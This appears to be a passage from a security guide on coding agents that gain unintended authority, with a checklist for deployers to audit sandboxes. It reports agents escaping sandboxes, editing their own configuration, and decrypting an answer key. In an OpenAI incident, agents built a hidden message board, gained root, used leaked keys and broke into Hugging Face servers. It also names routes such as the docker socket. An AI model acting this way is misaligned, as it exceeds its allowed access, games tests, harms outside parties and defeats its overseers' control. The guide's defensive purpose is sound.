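| Agent | What it could not do | What it tried instead | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Push a change to a code repository | A GitHub login that was already on its virtual machine | The login could only read, so it gave the agent no way to push |
| Copilot | Open files outside the project folder | Changing its own configuration to allow this | Keep the configuration where the agent cannot write |
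| Gemini CLI | Edit files in a certain folder | Editing them with a shell command | Apply the same limits to the shell |
| Codex | Find data that its user had deliberately kept elsewhere | Following a stray reference to the data | Keep the data on another machine |

These accounts are recollections with no logs to support them, from people who chose to comment on a story about this problem. They are useful for deciding where to look for excess authority, but not for estimating how often agents use it.

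### Earlier workarounds at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2024, OpenAI reported an early case from tests of its o1 model on security exercises. A fault had kept one exercise's target from starting. While looking for the cause, the model found a Docker interface that a misconfiguration had left open, and used it to get the answer without solving the exercise as intended. The remedy is to close such an interface or require credentials that the agent lacks. The case is weaker evidence about agents doing ordinary work than the Codex report, because the researchers had asked o1 to attack something, but OpenAI documented it directly.

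In similar incidents, Anthropic saw Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task. Anthropic does not explain how they got out, so the escapes could have involved software flaws, excess privilege or delegated authority. On another occasion, a model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key.

### OpenAI's package service

A much larger incident took place at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified software vulnerability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be very persistent. Each agent worked in its own container without direct internet access. To let agents install software, OpenAI ran an internal package service, based on JFrog Artifactory, which fetched packages from public sites and passed them on.

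According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used this service to exchange messages and reach the internet. Some then broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The package service could contact sites that the agents could not, so it involved delegated authority from the start. In using it, the agents relied partly on access that OpenAI had issued and partly on flaws in the software.

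### Access that worked as issued

Many of the agents' containers used the same credentials for the package service. In May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on the service asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the service became a message board. The agents used credentials that OpenAI had given them, so this required no software flaw.

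Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the message board that agents set up in July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that an agent could post there with only the permissions for installing packages, because the product is not designed to keep its users from communicating. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

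OpenAI intended to isolate these agents from one another. Separate containers kept their files and processes apart, but any service that two agents can both write to may connect them. To isolate agents, an owner has to give each one its own storage on the service or make the shared part read-only.

Some of OpenAI's training runs had a second service that let agents view web pages under central controls. In May, agents used it to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI had provided the service for browsing, but it also forwarded requests that changed an outside site. Approved services often grant more authority than their owners intended. The remedy is to limit the kinds of request the service forwards as well as the sites it contacts.

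To create the repository, the agents used keys that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. In July, one agent found 14 more of these keys in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. OpenAI had not granted this authority, and the keys' owners had not meant to. A website that receives a valid key generally cannot tell that a stranger is using it. An agent's owner therefore needs to do more than hide their own credentials if the agent can search the internet for other people's. Blocking the agent's connection to the website prevents it from using such a key there, and whoever leaked the key should replace it.

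During training, OpenAI asked an agent to publish a post on a local test site and make the post show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent found that its browser had root privileges, used them to give itself root access through the machine's sudo configuration, and then changed the time. The browser should have run under an ordinary account. Narrower sudo rules would not have helped, because a process with root privileges can usually rewrite them.

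Training rewarded the agent in cases like this one because it had completed the task. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Excess privilege in a training environment can therefore do lasting harm, since it may teach a model to look for excess privilege elsewhere.

### What depended on software flaws

The package service also had several previously unknown flaws. One kind let a caller choose where the service sent a request. Like Hardy's compiler, the service then used its own authority, here its network access, for a caller who lacked it. An update can fix such a flaw, but limiting the service to a few package sites would also have made the flaw much less useful to an agent.

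Another flaw made the service issue administrator credentials to callers entitled only to ordinary ones. OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog and helped it test the fixes.

On 9 July, two agents independently gained root on the virtual machine that contained their sandboxes. OpenAI does not explain how, so they could have exploited a flaw or used a privilege that somebody had left in place. When one agent tried to reach the internet directly, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. A control that still works when an agent has root inside its virtual machine is useful, but it also has to cover the services the agent may contact.

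Ten days later, agents exploited an already public kernel flaw to become root on a machine that ran the package service. The remedy is prompt patching, as it was for the software flaws in the controlled tests.

The agents also found credentials on OpenAI's machines and used them to read 956 entries in an internal store of passwords and keys. The credentials were valid, so the store was working normally when it accepted them. Updating the kernel would not have limited what each credential could open, so OpenAI also needed to do that separately. According to OpenAI, the attacks on its own infrastructure did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face.

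### Why the agents looked for other routes

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal evaluations. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had longer to work. The first message board started in May with a note from an agent that could not obtain a file its task depended on. Agents therefore seem especially likely to explore their surroundings when they have plenty of time and cannot finish their task by the intended route.

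The two investigations differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents could already produce the right answer, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would reject it unless they had obtained it by exploiting the intended vulnerability. In both accounts, nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

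Wijk and colleagues had access to raw records of the agents' reasoning, which makes their account of why the agents acted as they did particularly valuable. They worked at OpenAI for six days and accepted no payment, but had free use of OpenAI's models. There was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report before publication. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure or the company's planned remedies, so the public evidence on those comes mainly from OpenAI.

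### Removed safeguards and the question of frequency

OpenAI had removed some safeguards from the ExploitGym evaluation to measure the most its models could do. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous security work and without the instructions that OpenAI gives Codex about staying within bounds. No second model reviewed risky actions before the agents took them.

These differences probably matter a great deal. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that Codex's usual software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of its level under research conditions. The comparison is OpenAI's own and covers one benchmark, but it suggests that the July incident is a poor guide to how often a developer's coding agent will attack another company.

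The number of agents involved does not give us a rate either. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so the 1,200 on the message board were a small minority. But those 1,200 did not act independently. Once a few had set up the board, others found it and joined in, and without those few there might well have been no attack. For estimating frequency, the incident is therefore closer to one event than to 1,200.

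The report about Codex and the docker group is more relevant to most owners because it involves a developer using a released product on a personal computer, but the evidence for it is much weaker. One commenter assumed that the developer had turned off Codex's approval prompts, which would have removed a chance to stop the change. Nobody publishes an account of a session in which an agent lacks permission and simply reports the problem, so there is no total to compare the bad cases with. Together, the incidents are good evidence that agents sometimes use unintended authority without being told to, but they cannot show even roughly how often this happens.

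### Missed warnings and changes to confinement

OpenAI had several chances to stop the activity before July. In May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and saw forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. The staff who responded traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and learned that agents were using the package service as a message board, but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

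The package service then failed on 4 July under heavy use by the agents. Investigators found that somebody had gained administrator access to it, and OpenAI took it offline. Over the next two days, OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the functions with known flaws and removed the shared credentials from new workloads. The security evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again and begun leaving messages in folder names instead of in files.

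Fixing flaws does not remove delegated authority. OpenAI had closed the gaps it knew about, but agents could still send requests to a service with wider network access than their own, so they needed only one more flaw, which they found. Removing the service's outside connection, or giving agents a fixed set of packages, would have protected against flaws nobody had discovered.

OpenAI went further after it connected the activity to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. It required a small virtual machine for every workload in that research environment and initially denied them all outbound network access. It also removed the package service from the environment altogether. Its longer-term plan addresses several of the weaknesses separately:

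| Weakness | OpenAI's planned change |
|---|---|
| Code could gain control of the machine around its sandbox | Run high-risk or untrusted code in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with restricted access to the host |
| A shared service provided an indirect path to the internet | Deny high-risk workloads both direct and indirect internet access, apart from a cached service for specific work, and isolate, restrict or replace the other services they use |
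| A compromised workload could open new network connections | Enforce network limits with separate controls that the workload cannot change |
| Too much depended on one network control | Restrict the network independently at the sandbox and across the whole cluster |
| Staff did not recognise how serious the activity was | Monitor host machines for gains in privilege, set decoys for intruders, and build a tool that can quickly stop a whole class of evaluations |

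The change to shared services matters most for delegated authority, because a stronger virtual machine alone would not stop an agent from sending permitted requests to a service outside it. Several of the changes were still in progress when the report came out.

OpenAI is expanding its use of monitors that read a model's reasoning as well as its actions. It estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face, although it now knows what to look for. OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered a serious alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

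## What a deployer should check

A deployer can find most delegated authority by inspecting a running agent process. Linux provides the relevant facts about each process in files under /proc, and reading them changes nothing on the machine.

The reviewer should start the agent the way it will normally run, because an agent launched from a desktop terminal may have different groups and settings from one launched by a scheduler. She should inspect a command the agent has started, and then any MCP server or other tool that runs outside the sandbox. It is best to take the readings from the host, because some look different inside a sandbox and the agent may report its own confinement incorrectly.

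### Ten checks, in order

The list starts with what other programs will do at the agent's request, because a single unsafe action by one of them can give the agent root, however well the sandbox works.

| What to look at | Safe result | What that does not prove | How to fix a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The account and all its groups | A separate account, in no group that controls a root daemon or confers administrator rights | That every daemon will refuse this account | Move the agent to a new account and restart it |
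| 2. Unix sockets, local network services and connections already open | Only those the task needs, and none that leads to a program acting as root | That the remaining services are harmless | Hide the socket, close the connection or use a private network namespace |
| 3. Sudo and polkit rules for the account | Sudo permits nothing, and polkit refuses administrative actions | That every daemon consults polkit | Delete or narrow the rule, and do one-time setup before the agent starts |
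| 4. The no_new_privs setting, and any setuid programs the agent can run | The setting is on for every process the agent starts | Anything about daemons, which have their privileges already | Turn the setting on in the launcher, and leave setuid programs out of containers |
| 5. All five capability sets | The effective, permitted, inheritable and ambient sets are empty | That no other program will use root's powers for the agent | Drop every capability, then restore only what the task needs |
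| 6. The seccomp filter, and the SELinux label or AppArmor profile | A filter is active, and the kernel enforces a policy that suits the agent | That either one blocks a particular daemon | Load a stricter filter or profile |
| 7. Shared folders and writable files | The agent can write only to its project and temporary folders | That nobody will run what it writes there | Make other folders read-only, or give the agent a private copy |
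| 8. Credentials and service tokens | Short-lived ones, issued to this agent for this task | That the services will accept only harmless requests | Revoke them and issue narrower ones |
| 9. What happens if part of the sandbox is missing | The agent does not start | That the rules are the right ones | Turn on the product's strict setting, or make the launcher stop |
| 10. Versions of the kernel, container software and sandbox | All have the current security fixes | That permissions are narrow, or that no unknown flaws remain | Update, then restart whatever still runs the old version |

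### Groups, sockets and rules

A process's status file lists its groups by number, so the reviewer has to look up their names on the host. The reviewer should look for groups whose members can control Docker or LXD or use sudo, and any group with direct access to the disks. Inside a user namespace, a group that has no ID there appears as "nogroup", but the kernel still applies the membership when it checks file permissions, so someone checking from inside the sandbox could miss the docker group.

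NVIDIA recommends sandboxing a developer's whole editing environment, including hooks and the scripts that start MCP servers, and running it all under a separate user account where possible. The separate account is the most useful fix, because it also keeps the agent from using the developer's sudo rules or reading her private files.

For sockets, the reviewer can list everything listening on the host, note which account runs each service, and see which sockets exist in the agent's directory tree. The reviewer can also check the agent process's open files for inherited connections, which stay open even when the socket is hidden.

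A deployer needs to know which mechanism the sandbox chose on each machine, because the same product can give different protection on different machines. Agent-sandbox, a tool that confines coding agents on shared research computers, uses bubblewrap if it can, then Firejail (a similar program), then Landlock. *Security Policy*, part of the tool's documentation, rates protection against escape through Unix sockets as partial with bubblewrap or Firejail, because abstract sockets stay reachable, and as nonexistent with Landlock. Newer versions of Landlock can restrict both abstract and pathname sockets, but only if the sandbox uses those features.

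Sudo can list the rules that apply to a given account. This is more reliable than reading the configuration file, because the listing includes rules that apply through the user's groups and any held in a central directory. Polkit can list its actions and their defaults, but an administrator's local rules are small programs, so somebody has to read them. The actions for installing packages, managing services and mounting drives are a sensible place to start.

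### Three good readings and a bad one

Suppose the reviewer opens the status file of a command that an agent has just started and finds these lines:

| Field | Reading | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| CapEff | 0000000000000000 | The process has no effective capabilities |
| NoNewPrivs | 1 | The process cannot gain privilege by starting a program |
| Seccomp | 2 | At least one seccomp filter is active |
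| Groups | 984 1000 | On this machine, 984 is the docker group |

If a sandboxed process can reach Docker's socket, it can probably have the Docker daemon do almost anything that root can. A deployer who checks only that seccomp is enabled could miss this.

Connecting to the Docker socket requires no capability, only write permission, which the docker group has. The no_new_privs setting does not affect the Docker daemon, which already runs as root. The seccomp reading shows that a filter exists, but not whether it blocks Unix sockets.

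The kernel keeps these three settings separately from the process's groups, so they are the same whether or not the developer belongs to the docker group. A script that recorded only these settings would not detect the problem, and would show no change after somebody fixed it.

A process with CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE, no seccomp filter and no_new_privs turned off does worse on the first three readings. It is more exposed to flaws in the kernel and in setuid programs. But if its account belongs to no powerful group and has no sudo rules, it cannot simply have Docker act as root on its behalf.

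An agent in the docker group may still be unable to connect to the Docker socket, because the sandbox may hide the socket or SELinux may block the connection. The reviewer has to check both. She should remove the agent from the group even if the socket is hidden, in case somebody exposes it later, and then restart the agent.

### Readings that are easy to misjudge

A process in its own user namespace may appear to have every capability, so the reviewer should compare its user namespace with the host's before reporting a problem. A full bounding set is also normal and grants no capabilities by itself.

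The reviewer has to find the seccomp filter's rules in the launcher's configuration, because the status file doesn't show them. Agent-sandbox's filter, for example, blocks a list of risky system calls, such as those for loading a new kernel, and allows the rest. The status file gives the same seccomp reading for this filter as for a much stricter one.

AppArmor's "complain" mode and SELinux's "permissive" mode log violations without blocking them. Administrators use these modes to test new rules and can easily forget to turn them off. Finding a profile on the agent's process is therefore enough only if the kernel is enforcing it.

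The deployer should check which programs outside the sandbox will read or run the contents of each folder the agent can write to. Anthropic warns against giving the agent write access to folders that hold programs other users or the system run by name. It also advises installing its sandbox runtime outside every folder the agent can change, since an agent could otherwise alter the program meant to confine it.

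Credentials can be in the environment, in readable files, in a forwarded SSH agent or in a browser that is already logged in. The reviewer should record each credential's name and what it permits, but not print its value where the agent can see it. Anthropic points out that whatever Claude reads goes to the model's provider, with or without a sandbox.

A missing file can silently weaken a sandbox. Agent-sandbox lets its user name files that the agent must not open, but until version 0.12.0, it skipped any that did not exist yet. It now creates an empty file for each missing one and prints a warning, and it does not start if it cannot create the file. Anthropic's sandbox runtime does not start if its settings file is empty or invalid, but it still starts if the default settings file is missing. The start-up log should therefore show that the sandbox loaded the owner's rules, not just that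 it started.

After an update, a machine normally keeps running its old kernel until somebody restarts it, so the reviewer should check the running version as well as the installed one. *Frontier AI*, advice from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), recommends frequent and timely patching. The centre expects people to use AI extensively to find flaws in open-source software, which includes Linux, Docker and bubblewrap.

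### What each kind of isolation removes

A deployer who finds several bad results may prefer to change how the agent runs instead of fixing them one at a time.

| Source of authority | Dedicated account | Hardened container | Container with gVisor | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's groups and sudo rules | Gone | Gone unless the owner passes them in | Gone unless the owner passes them in | Gone |
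| Daemons on the host | Those open to every user remain | Gone unless the owner shares a socket or the host's network | Gone unless the owner shares a socket or the host's network | Gone unless the owner forwards a connection |
| Setuid programs | Remain unless no_new_privs is on | Gone if no_new_privs is on | Matter only inside the sandbox | Matter only inside the virtual machine |
| Flaws in the host's kernel | Remain | Remain, though the agent can reach less of the code | Mostly out of reach, but gVisor may have flaws | Mostly out of reach, but the virtual machine software may have flaws |
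| Writable shared folders | Remain | Remain | Remain | Remain |
| Credentials the agent holds | Remain | Remain | Remain | Remain |
| Permitted network services | Remain | Remain | Remain | Remain |

Stronger isolation does not address the last three rows, because the owner granted that access on purpose. In July 2026, Red Hat ran the same coding agent in three set-ups: a small virtual machine, NVIDIA's OpenShell, and OpenShell inside a virtual machine. In each, its staff ran a kernel exploit and a command that tried to send secrets to an outside address. The virtual machine alone stopped only the exploit, OpenShell alone stopped only the leak, and the combination stopped both. Red Hat sells the virtual machine product and tried only one attack of each kind, but the results are what one would expect from the two designs.

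A virtual machine also needs hardening. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, endorses Dinaburg's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain an agent skilled in attacking software, because it exposes too much code. Even a virtual display adds code that an agent could attack, so the deployer should turn off any virtual device the agent's work does not require.

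Adding an isolation layer can weaken an existing one. Claude Code's shell sandbox runs inside an unprivileged container only in a special mode. Anthropic says this mode considerably weakens the sandbox and should be used only where something else enforces the isolation. The container then provides most of the protection, so it deserves most of the reviewer's attention.

For an agent that edits and tests a trusted project, a dedicated account inside a hardened container is probably enough. An agent that handles strangers' code, builds containers or works unattended near anything valuable should have a virtual machine as well.

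### Official guidance

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is stricter and sets a virtual machine as the minimum in the advice that Marchand and colleagues cite. HMCTS's *Agentic Coding*, a standard for developers at the courts service of England and Wales, instead requires them to run agents in a development container, which on Linux normally shares the host's kernel. The container separates an agent from the developer's other projects but does not meet the NCSC's minimum.

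The NCSC published advice specifically about agents on 20 August 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that it is interim and that formal guidance will replace it. The advice leaves organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they will accept, and then to choose controls to match. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, it includes a scale for isolating the agent's computing, from no separation at all to dedicated hardware. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, sets out a similar scale for network access:

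| Level | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet |
| 2 | An approved list of destinations |
| 3 | Only the service that runs its model |
| 4 | Nothing outside, with the model running inside the sandbox |

A reviewer should count indirect connections when deciding which level applies. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access in July 2026, but an internal package service carried their requests out. The NCSC also tells organisations to consider the networks and services an agent can reach indirectly.

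The NCSC also advises giving each agent its own identity, separate from any person's, with short-lived credentials and only the permissions its task requires. API keys, SSH keys and logged-in sessions all add to the damage an agent could do. Because agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them, the NCSC recommends using several layers of isolation and regularly validating the settings.

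*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, suggests considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since other solutions may carry less risk. A fixed script with one narrow permission is much easier to review than an agent with a shell.

Older container standards are more specific about Linux settings, though they were not written for agents. The US standards institute NIST warns in its *Application Container Security Guide* (2017) that containers do not offer as clear a security boundary as virtual machines, and recommends that containers share a kernel only with others of similar purpose and sensitivity. The CIS Docker Benchmark, a checklist from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, has items on who may control the Docker daemon,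 whether Docker's socket is mounted in any container, and whether containers can gain new privileges. These are among the most useful items for an agent's owner, but the benchmark also covers many less important settings, so a machine can score well overall and still fail the item about the socket.

### When strict settings break the work

Many developers object, with some reason, that strict settings break builds and tests, and that people then turn the whole sandbox off. Anthropic lists both Docker and the file-watching program Watchman as incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox. Agent-sandbox's developers chose not to block a call that lets programs run from memory without a file on disk, because PyTorch and other machine learning software need it. They also left debuggers working and the network open.

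The objection is much weaker for some of the ten checks than for others. An agent that never builds containers doesn't need to be in the docker group, and few coding tasks need a sudo rule. Most of the complaints are about seccomp filters and network limits. A sensible compromise is to be strict about anything that leads to root on the host and more flexible about the rest. If a build needs a debugger, allowing one inside the sandbox is far better than running the whole build outside it. An agent that needs Docker can have its own daemon in a virtual machine.

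NVIDIA recommends asking the user to approve any action that would break the isolation, each time the agent attempts it. This is safer than a permanent exception, but it works only if prompts are rare enough for people to read them. If the same harmless request keeps appearing, the owner should add a narrow rule that allows it.

Some of the friction comes from agents that treat a refusal as a fault to fix. Agent-sandbox's developers found that an agent that has not been told about its sandbox typically tries sudo, edits system files or installs packages when denied access. They now add a short notice to each agent's instructions that explains the limits and tells it to report refusals to the user. They say this is not a security boundary, since a manipulated agent can ignore the notice. It may still make strict settings easier to work with.

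Organisations can also introduce autonomy gradually. The NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours, when people are around to notice problems, and moving to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. That gives developers a chance to report broken builds before they are tempted to switch the controls off.

The evidence on how often people disable a sandbox for this reason is mostly anecdotal. A company worried about it can require Claude Code's built-in sandbox through central settings. Adding a development container to a repository does not force people to use it, because Claude Code also runs outside the container. Anthropic recommends device management software to prevent people from running it there.

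### Repeating the review

A review covers one configuration, and small changes can undo it. The owner does not need to repeat every check each time.

| What changed | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new MCP server, plugin or hook | Everything, for the new process |
| Group membership, or a sudo or polkit rule | The account's groups and all the rules that apply to it |
| New software on the host | New daemons, sockets, setuid programs and groups |
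| A shared folder or network connection | Reachable sockets and services, writable files and readable credentials |
| A key's permissions on an outside service | What the agent can now do with that key |
| The sandbox or its settings | All the process's status readings, reachable sockets, writable folders and behaviour when a part is missing |
| The kernel, distribution or container software | The running versions, the policy in force and which mechanisms the sandbox now uses |

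The easiest way to do this is to save the results of the first review somewhere the agent cannot write, and compare later results with them. The comparison should use the settings in force, not just one configuration file. According to Anthropic's May 2026 guide, for example, lists of writable folders from company, user and project settings are combined rather than overriding one another, so a project could make another folder writable without anybody editing the company's file.

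Some changes to an agent's privileges don't appear in its configuration. An administrator may add the account to a group in a central directory, or an outside service may give an existing key new permissions. The owner should also repeat the full review at regular intervals to catch these changes. The NCSC advises asking during that review whether the agent still needs its current level of autonomy.

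An incident is another reason to repeat the check. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered its test design after agents in one of its security tests acted against real people. The institute resumed most of its evaluations about two months after reporting the incident.

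The review should include a rehearsal of stopping the agent. *Securing AI testing environments*, which ASD's ACSC published in November 2026, recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures and using credentials that staff can revoke quickly. The guidance is for test environments, but the rehearsal is just as important in ordinary use when an agent can have other processes act for it. A container that the Docker daemon started for an agent normally keeps running after the agent process ends, and so does a service that the agent had systemd start, so the owner has to find and stop them separately.
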